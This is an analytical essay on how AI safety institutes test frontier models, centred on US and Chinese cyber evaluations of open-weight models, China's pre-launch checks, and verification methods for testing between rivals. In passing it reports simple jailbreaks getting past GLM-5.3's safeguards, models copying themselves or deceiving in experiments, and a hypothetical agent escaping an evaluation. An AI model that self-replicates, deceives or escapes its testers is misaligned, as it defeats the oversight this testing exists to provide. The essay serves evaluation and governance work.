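Both institutes probably express the lag in months because defenders can use it to plan. If a closed model can already break into a certain kind of network, a model that anyone can download may be able to do the same in four to seven months, without the filters. Hospitals and banks have until then to repair their systems. The attack will probably also be cheaper. At advertised prices, one run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far.

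UK AISI warned that the figure might not hold, because nobody knew how quickly open models would match the jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model but before its weights were public. UK AISI wrote in its study of open models that it would run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released them after the joint assessment, under a custom licence.

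Moonshot probably took no part in the testing. The institutes describe no help from the company, and they tested K3 with its safeguards in place. They compared it with versions of the closed American models that had the outer safeguards switched off, which only the developers could provide. The difference had little effect on the results, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

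Not having the weights limited the institutes' testing. NIST states that they ran only a selection of cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but does not explain the setup. The model was probably running on Moonshot's computers, which would have given the institutes good reason to hold back their private tests.

K3 performed well below the best American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker make the target run any program. The best American models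 achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

But K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do, in April. K3 averaged 17 steps, about the same as the 16 that Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged under the same limit of 100 million tokens. That would put K3 about five months behind, within the British range for earlier models.

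K3's overall cyber score is less certain than other models' because CAISI had to calculate it from ExploitBench alone. The token limit may also have counted against K3 if it needs more text than other models to do the same work. UK AISI had already acknowledged that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, since it makes no special effort to get the best performance from each one.

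### GLM-5.3

Three weeks after the Kimi assessment, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company made the model available on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation, as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights before. The journalists Baptista and Chen add that Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

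CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it fits CAISI's earlier findings on GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when CAISI set it to build attacks as an agent.

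Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3, but its first run badly underestimated the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. In that run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, far below its predecessor. Staff read the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that scores an attack. They changed three settings related to the model's reasoning, including whether the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, and the score rose to 8.34.

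| Tester | GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% (best of three attempts) |
| Z.ai | None published | 54.4% |

With the corrected settings, the three testers' results for GLM-5.3 are close, and CAISI's is higher at least partly because it counted the best of three attempts. This is good evidence that CAISI did not distort its score to suit American policy. The Japanese institute noticed its mistake because a new model had done implausibly worse than the old one. If the wrong settings had lowered GLM-5.3's score by only a few points, perhaps nobody would have checked. A developer working with the testers would probably have spotted the mistake at once.

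GLM-5.3's results also partly answer the question that UK AISI left open in July. CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 roughly matched that score, on this one benchmark, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution for seven of the 41 flaws, and the whole set cost about $679 to run.

The benchmark has limits that apply to every model. The V8 flaws it uses are already known, so they may have appeared in a model's training data, and V8 runs without the further protections of a real browser. By August, Anthropic's newer models were ahead, with Mythos 5 scoring 78% in Z.ai's own comparison.

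As of 6 December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's publications included no evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model. The most recent Chinese model on the list was GLM-5.3.

### What testing without consent cannot do

Most of these findings arrived about a month after the model did.

| Model | Available from | Findings published | Days between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
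| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 |

Some of the delay is administrative. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later (CAISI 2026). But even an instant evaluation would have come after the release, which is a more serious problem for open-weight models than for closed ones. When UK AISI finds a jailbreak in a Claude model that is already on sale, Anthropic can still add a filter, block accounts or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a developer that has published weights loses those options permanently, because it cannot recall the copies. Early testing would therefore be most valuable for Chinese open-weight models, which Western governments never get to see before release.

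The interval before Moonshot and Z.ai published their weights partly avoids this problem. For up to two weeks, foreign testers could use the model like any customer while the developer could still change it or withhold the weights. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four days before the deadline for the weights. There is no sign that the institutes showed Moonshot their findings first, and four days is little time to retrain a model. Improving the model's refusals would not have achieved much anyway, since anyone with the weights can remove those refusals. The useful decision at that stage is whether to publish the weights at all, and a company is unlikely to change its plans because of a report from a government that calls it an adversary.

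This kind of testing also can't show what the next model will be able to do. CAISI learned about GLM-5.3's abilities at the same time as Z.ai's customers. Before that, it could only extrapolate from earlier models, and a linear trend would have given little warning of a jump from 21% to about 61% on ExploitBench in two months. The institutes sometimes see such jumps in American companies' models weeks before the public does.

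The published reports include few of the deeper tests that open weights make possible. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place, although an attacker could easily remove them. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI's remit also mentions backdoors in foreign systems, but the evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no search for them. Such a search would be difficult because a hidden behaviour may appear only after a trigger that the tester would have to guess.

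This testing also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights, which they do for their own commercial reasons. If Z.ai or Moonshot kept its best model closed, CAISI would again have to test it through the company's own service, as it probably did with Kimi K3, and the company could close CAISI's account.

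## Chinese testing of American models, and US–China talks on the subject

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so Chinese institutes cannot download them the way CAISI can download China's best models. The companies also do not offer these models to the public in mainland China, but Chinese researchers have still tested several of them after release. China has a compulsory pre-release check, but it covers only services for the Chinese public, so it does not apply to American companies that stay out of that market.

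### China's check before launch

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have governed chatbots and image generators open to the public in mainland China since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. A provider must complete a security assessment and register its service (a procedure called filing) if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general-purpose chatbot could. The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their models to the public.

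The company first tests its own model, then sends the CAC's provincial office a report on the results, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and try the model themselves, and the national office then reviews the case. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document from February 2024, explains what the company must test. (A national standard with much the same content replaced it in November 2025.) It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions on these risks, plus separate banks of questions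 that the model should refuse and questions that it should answer. There are three main pass marks:

- On at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- On at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
- On at least 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The third mark stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every mention of Chinese history or politics.

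These tests have little in common with those of UK AISI and CAISI. The document tells providers to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks. A high refusal rate is also weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 could probably have met a 95% refusal mark, although jailbreaks easily got past its safeguards.

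The Measures also regulate services, so they do not clearly cover the publication of weights. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights and described the delay as its own safety decision.

American frontier developers have had no reason to file because they do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API access from there in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Under the 2024 document, providers that build on someone else's foundation model must use one already on file, so they cannot use an unfiled American model. Apple, which needed a model for the AI features on iPhones sold in China, turned to Alibaba. To file, an American developer would have to give the CAC its test questions and keyword lists and train its model to follow Chinese rules on political speech.

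### The possible counterparts

No Chinese body combines government staff, a large technical team and early access to several companies' models, as UK AISI does. The work is spread across several organisations.

| Body | Relation to the government | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAC | The regulator itself | Decides on filings |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of universities, laboratories and state institutes, with official support | Represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes |
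| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | A research institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Writes standards and runs safety benchmarks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A state-backed research laboratory | Develops models and evaluates frontier risks |
| Concordia AI | A private organisation in Beijing | Monitors risks in Chinese and foreign models |

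On paper, the association looks most like a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its founders launched it as China's equivalent in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. Its Chinese name translates as a "research network", with the word "development" placed before "safety". CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory are members, and members like these would probably do any testing the association took part in.

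CAICT is the research body closest to the government and has useful ties with industry. In December 2024, an alliance it helps run obtained safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Shanghai laboratory has published more on the dangers that concern the British and American institutes, but it builds its own family of models, Intern. An American company that gave it an unreleased model would therefore be sharing that model with a competitor, which UK AISI is not.

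### Chinese results on American models

The best-known Chinese test of an American model used open weights. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B the tools to work as agents and told each to copy itself. Llama produced a separate running copy in 50% of its trials and Qwen in 90%. The researchers overstated this result when they said that the models had crossed a "red line", because each model had been told to copy itself and had access to its own files. A closed model trying to escape would first have to steal its weights from the developer and find a powerful computer to run them on. But the experiment did show that the last step, starting a running copy, was already easy for models that anybody could download.

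In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published a much broader study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It tested Chinese and American models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in seven areas: hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, automated AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. For each area the laboratory defined a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk.

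No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line in hacking or automated AI research. Most crossed the yellow line in persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it in deception and self-replication. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. The American institute had been similarly unsure about biology in 2024. The hacking result is out of date because it came nine months before Mythos Preview took over one of UK AISI's simulated company networks.

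The Shanghai study set thresholds and then judged models against them, which the joint US–UK reports of 2024 had not done. The thresholds are open to dispute, but they let readers see what results would have alarmed the testers.

Concordia AI began regular monitoring in November 2025. Its first report covered 50 models from 15 Chinese, American and European developers, and combined their scores for dangerous abilities and safeguards into a risk index. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stable, low risk by this measure. Two months earlier, CAISI had also found American models harder to misuse than DeepSeek's. The agreement is some evidence for the finding, because a Beijing organisation has no obvious reason to favour American companies.

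All the American models in these three studies were already on the market or free to download. The testers had to reach the closed models over a network, presumably through a foreign cloud service or an intermediary, given the companies' restrictions on China. They could not get the versions with reduced safeguards that Anthropic gives to its government partners, so a refusal may have hidden what a model knew. Their access to the closed models is also easier to lose than CAISI's access to Chinese open-weight models.

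### What the governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. The two sides announced no joint work. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the formal AI talks did not resume under Biden.

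Unofficial contacts continued. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on his seven years in a private US–China dialogue on AI and national security, and discusses cyberattacks and biological threats as shared concerns.

The official talks restarted under Trump, at three meetings with Xi in 2026.

| Occasion | What the two sides agreed | What one side proposed or expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
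| Beijing, May | A new round of talks on AI safety | A protocol to keep the most powerful models from hostile groups |
| Washington, September | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI |
| Bessent's speech in New York, 10 November | Nothing new | An exchange of "best practices" for testing models before release |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account | Coordination on safety, which Xi called for |

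The May protocol came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. AI was a minor subject at the Trump-Xi summit. Neither government's summary mentioned the wider competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

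By September the Americans wanted, more specifically, to discuss monitoring attacks by AI agents, which had broken into real organisations over the summer (Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports the discussion and describes the mistrust around the system. Both governments confirmed the channel and the dialogue after Xi's state visit later that week.

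ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Both promise a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither mentions testing. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but because the governments described their agreement differently, an American description of what China will do on testing needs Chinese confirmation.

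That caution applies to the one official statement about pre-release testing, which Bessent made in the speech on 10 November. He said Washington expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before launch, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list pre-release checks.

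The two governments could exchange testing practices without showing each other unreleased models. CAISI could explain how it runs a hacking test, and the CAC could explain how it builds a bank of questions. But their tests measure such different things that the officials might have little to compare. The Shanghai laboratory or Concordia AI would have more to discuss with CAISI, since they study the same dangers.

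The incident channel is the firmer result, but neither government has said publicly what counts as a serious incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. A test that goes wrong is an obvious candidate for such an incident. If an agent escaped from a British or American evaluation and entered a Chinese company's network, Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. EconoTimes cites a similar warning from Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

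In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent described the understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions as one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers the interview, includes nothing about testing models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

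### How each side explains its position

Chinese officials present their country as the one asking for cooperation. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning spoke against political divisions in AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). This position continues China's complaint in Geneva about American restrictions. It also serves China's interests, because the country that is behind gains more from shared access and common rules.

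Chinese scholars have been hopeful about the talks but have not expected much soon. A centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation "promising" and thought the May summit had made the discussion more pragmatic. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September plans for working-level contact as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relations.

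American caution stems from a fear of losing the lead in AI. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days later, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, according to an article reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

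Bessent says that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of stealing American technology, partly through distillation. A Chinese tester with early access to a Claude or GPT model could collect its answers for distillation, and nobody outside China could check how they were used. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Since the administration restricts remote use of chips, it is unlikely to let Chinese testers use an unreleased model remotely.

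*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials still think talks are worthwhile because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can learn about American weaknesses in the same way, which may be why Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

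## Why rivals are excluded, and what would let them in

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, and neither is publicly known to have let the other's government test one before launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that no third party was known to have tested a Chinese system before deployment, and suggested legal barriers, language and geopolitical sensitivity as reasons.

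*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of working with a rival on AI safety: the work may advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues judge that research on verification and common protocols is less risky in these ways than shared infrastructure or evaluations. Testing an unreleased model is therefore among the harder forms of cooperation for rivals, but some of the obstacles are much easier to remove than others.

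### Testing a model means using it

A Chinese tester with access to a Mythos-class model could ask it to find flaws in real software, or could save its answers to train a Chinese model. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report relayed by Semafor. MacCarthy and Schonander write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that Anthropic's programme for defensive use of the model had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

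How much a tester gains depends on the test. A few hundred short answers are of little use for distillation, which requires huge numbers of them. But a rival that repeated UK AISI's simulated network attack with Mythos Preview, under the same limits, could get up to a billion tokens of work from one of the world's best hacking models. The tests that reveal the most about hacking ability also give the tester the most use of the model.

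The obvious remedy is to hold the test on the host's premises. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, the visitors submit a limited number of questions, and the answers stay in the building. UK AISI already works partly this way, since it usually accesses models that run on the companies' machines. But a tight limit on use would make a dangerous model look safer. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a visitor allowed a hundredth as many tokens would have seen a much weaker attacker. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that joint tests may give visitors privileged access to the model and the testing system, and that visitors could tamper with either.

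Choussat and Khoja's *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving foreign inspectors far more access. Under its "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, work logs and code. Choussat and Khoja accept that this would expose trade secrets but argue that the secrets leak anyway, because staff change jobs and foreign spies can bribe insiders or break into networks.

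This argument is not enough to support their proposal. A rival that has to steal a secret needs time and may get only part of it, whereas an inspector with access to the code could read all of it. They cite as precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads. Those inspectors learned little about how to build a warhead from counting them, but reading an AI company's code would teach an inspector a great deal about how to build its model. Their proposal is also meant to police an agreed slowdown in AI development, and two governments that had agreed to one would already have overcome most of the distrust that prevents testing now.

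### What a tester learns about safeguards

UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could help Anthropic strengthen the model. A rival could keep a similar finding secret and use it after launch. There is some reason to fear this. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. A group like that would benefit from a jailbreak unknown to the developer.

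The two sides could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand that only a pass or fail on each question, or a total score, would leave the test room. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the plane first or supply its own. In an AI test, the host could likewise supply the testing computer and let the visitors inspect it. The treaty is a mixed precedent, though, because the United States left it in 2020 and Russia a year later.

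Reporting only pass or fail would also hide mistakes in the test, and allied testers have made several. Japan's institute badly underestimated GLM-5.3 at first and found the cause by reading the records. If it had received only a pass-or-fail result, it might have passed one of the most capable open-weight hacking models as nearly harmless.

A developer would get little benefit from the verdict either. It would learn from a "fail" that a weakness existed somewhere in a category, but not the details needed to repair it, and the rival would learn where to look after the launch. The developer could ask for the transcript of each failure while the visitors received only the total. That seems the best arrangement for safety, but the visitors would be helping a competitor and would presumably want the same in return.

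### Secret questions

The testing government also has secrets to protect, because its questions may reveal what it knows about a weapon or which networks it considers vulnerable. Even when testing an ally's models, UK AISI agreed to leave classified information out of its questions.

Test methods can be sensitive too. Bucknall and colleagues note that elicitation techniques can make a model more capable in ordinary use. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers in tests and is now part of some products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, also says that testing for a capability is close to building it, but calls technical discussions of such tests "delicate but doable".

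Shared test sets would avoid the problem if both governments wrote questions that neither considered secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with subjects such as false or biased content, where a test need not reveal anything about weapons or national defences. But governments want early access because of other dangers. A developer can also train its model to answer the shared questions correctly without making it any safer in general.

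A neutral operator could keep both sides' test questions secret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could be an "honest broker" on technical subjects because neither AI superpower created it, though they have in mind research more than running tests between the two powers. Beijing would have good reason to object, because UK AISI has tested a Chinese model jointly with CAISI and depends on Washington's goodwill for access to American models. Singapore might be more acceptable, since it has led international testing exercises and its national programme builds on a Chinese model. Any such operator would be an obvious target for spies because it would hold both powers' secret questions.

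The operator could instead be a machine. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program and its data even from the computer's owner. The chip can also sign a statement of what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to use one for AI tests:

1. The developer prepares its model.
2. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test program and the questions into the protected area.
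3. The program runs the test and publishes a signed result, without showing the weights to the auditor or the questions to the developer.
4. After release, users receive signed evidence that they are dealing with the audited model.

The design also requires the machine to keep no data between runs, so that leftover prompts cannot carry information out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses this kind of computing alongside zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it.

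Such a machine could protect a test against a curious company, but protecting it against a government is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the problem as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but expresses doubt that existing chips are secure enough. At the time, the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 chip worked on only one chip at a time, while frontier models usually run across several. NVIDIA had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. The arrangement is also politically difficult, because a Chinese tester would have to trust a signature from an American company's chip, and an American developer would be very unlikely to put its weights on a Chinese one.

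The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a larger version, a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without revealing the data. According to the paper, it could be possible to verify AI work in data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. A single test site would need far fewer trusted chips than an inspection system for every data centre, so it could probably be ready sooner. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found a gap between the secure testing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use.

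### Legal barriers

The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 showed that Washington could cut off every foreign tester in an afternoon, even though lawyers disputed its authority over remote use. To let a Chinese institute in, the government could use the same system to license named people for one model and one test. It has already made a similar exception for selected American partners.

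But officials would not exempt even Britain, and a licence for a Chinese institute would be far harder to defend. MacCarthy and Schonander favour talks with China but want Chinese access to the latest American models kept off the agenda. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive".

The companies would also have to agree. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) defended the company's ban on Chinese-owned customers on the grounds that AI companies should put American national security first. Chhabra led the American technical team at the 2024 Geneva talks, so this is not the view of someone opposed to all contact with Beijing.

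It is also unclear which bodies would sign an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI and finds that none clearly controls testing, release decisions or talks with China on reducing risk. China spreads the work over even more bodies, and some of those with authority lack the skill to evaluate frontier models. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

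Law is probably the easiest obstacle for a government to remove once it wants to. The September request to keep new models from UK AISI apparently involved no legal order, and it ended without any change in the law. Licences would do more to reassure a company that its cooperation was legal than to persuade Washington to allow it.

### What China could offer in return

CAISI can download most of China's best models and test them for as long as it likes. American officials therefore have little reason to let China test an unreleased Claude or GPT model in exchange for access to Chinese models. This bargaining problem would remain even if every technical safeguard worked.

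China could offer a full test of a model before its developer publishes the weights, while the company can still decide to keep them private. The test would also give American hospitals and banks a little more warning.

An exchange on these terms would still be uneven. The United States would receive a few weeks' notice of a model perhaps four to eight months behind its own best, and China would get an early look at the frontier. Chinese companies might suspect that Washington wanted to talk them out of publishing their model weights. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks for that purpose, since China would see it as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the Trump administration itself encourages American open-weight models. If Chinese companies started keeping their best models closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the exchange would become more equal and CAISI would have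 more reason to want it.

Even American rivals have found such exchanges difficult. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's public models in 2025. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. They had similar models to trade and answered to the same government, yet the test they completed did not include unreleased models.

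Incident reports are easier to exchange because they don't require access to a model. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to be able to warn quickly of serious incidents involving its own models. A Chinese warning that an agent had escaped from a test would be useful to American network operators whatever model the agent ran on, and an American warning would help China in the same way.

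But each government would be reporting on itself. It would have reason to stay silent about an embarrassing accident, and the other side could not easily tell whether silence meant that nothing had gone wrong. UK AISI quickly reported its July incident, but it is a public body in a country with a free press, and it also had to warn the people affected. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident and on who must report what to whom. Even in a well-run system, warnings would come too late to replace a pre-release test.

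### Checking that the tested model is the released one

A company that distrusts foreign testers could give them a tamer model than the one it plans to sell. Testers from friendly countries already face a similar problem, without any intent to deceive them. The British and American institutes tested an early, unfinished version of o1, and two versions of Mythos Preview with the same name performed differently. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model's name does not establish which configuration someone tested or which one a company is running now.

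The proposed remedy is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a secure chip could hash the weights and code during the test and sign the result with its private key. After release, a chip running the public version would do the same, and an inspector would compare the two hashes without seeing the weights.

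Checking that a released model is the one that was tested is easy if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download the published files and compute the hash. For a closed model, the inspector needs secure chips in the developer's data centres, and the company could still run the tested version on the machines that have those chips and a different version on the rest. The check therefore works best on Chinese models, which foreigners can already examine after release, and worst on the American models that China cannot examine.

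*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another way to detect a substitution. When a model answers a question, its artificial neurons take on values that depend on its weights. A client can check a small sample of these values, and a substantially different model would be unable to reproduce many of them. This check could expose a company that had swapped in another model altogether, but it may be less reliable if the company had only retrained the tested model slightly to remove a safeguard.

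The weights are also only part of what a customer uses. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have different safeguards, but their weights might well have the same fingerprint. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) recommends a separate fingerprint, or hash, for every part of a deployed agent, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the documents it can search and the software that processes its answers. The identity check passes only if every hash matches.

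That is more secure but harder to use, because companies often change prompts and filters, and a fingerprint cannot show whether a change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake and deleting a safeguard both produce a mismatch. The check also conflicts with a main purpose of early testing, which is to find flaws that the developer can repair before release. A repaired model no longer matches the tested one, so the two sides would have to repeat at least part of the test after every repair.

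### A hypothetical exchange of 200 questions

Suppose an American and a Chinese company each have a model a month from release. The two governments agree on a bank of 5,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons that a model should refuse, and on what counts as a refusal. On the day of the test, they draw 200 at random. A machine that both sides have inspected sends the requests to each model and grades the answers. For each model, it reports only the number of failures, which is zero in both cases, and a fingerprint of the complete system. Only a model's developer can read its answers.

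If a model's true failure rate on such requests is p, the chance that it passes all 200 is (1 − p)^200. At p = 1.5%, that chance is just under 5%. The governments can therefore say with 95% confidence that each model fails on no more than about 1.5% of requests like these. Dividing three by the number of questions is a quick way to get this figure.

This assurance is modest, because a model that fails once in every 200 requests would still get a perfect score in more than a third of such tests. If the true failure rate were 1.5%, an attacker who tried 100 different requests would have a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the two sides would need about 3,000 questions without a failure.

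The calculation also assumes that the 200 questions are independent and correctly graded. If they were 20 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treated all ten wordings alike, the limit would be about 14%. The grading model in the 2024 American tests sometimes disagreed with staff, and an exchange that depends on zero failures leaves little room for such errors.

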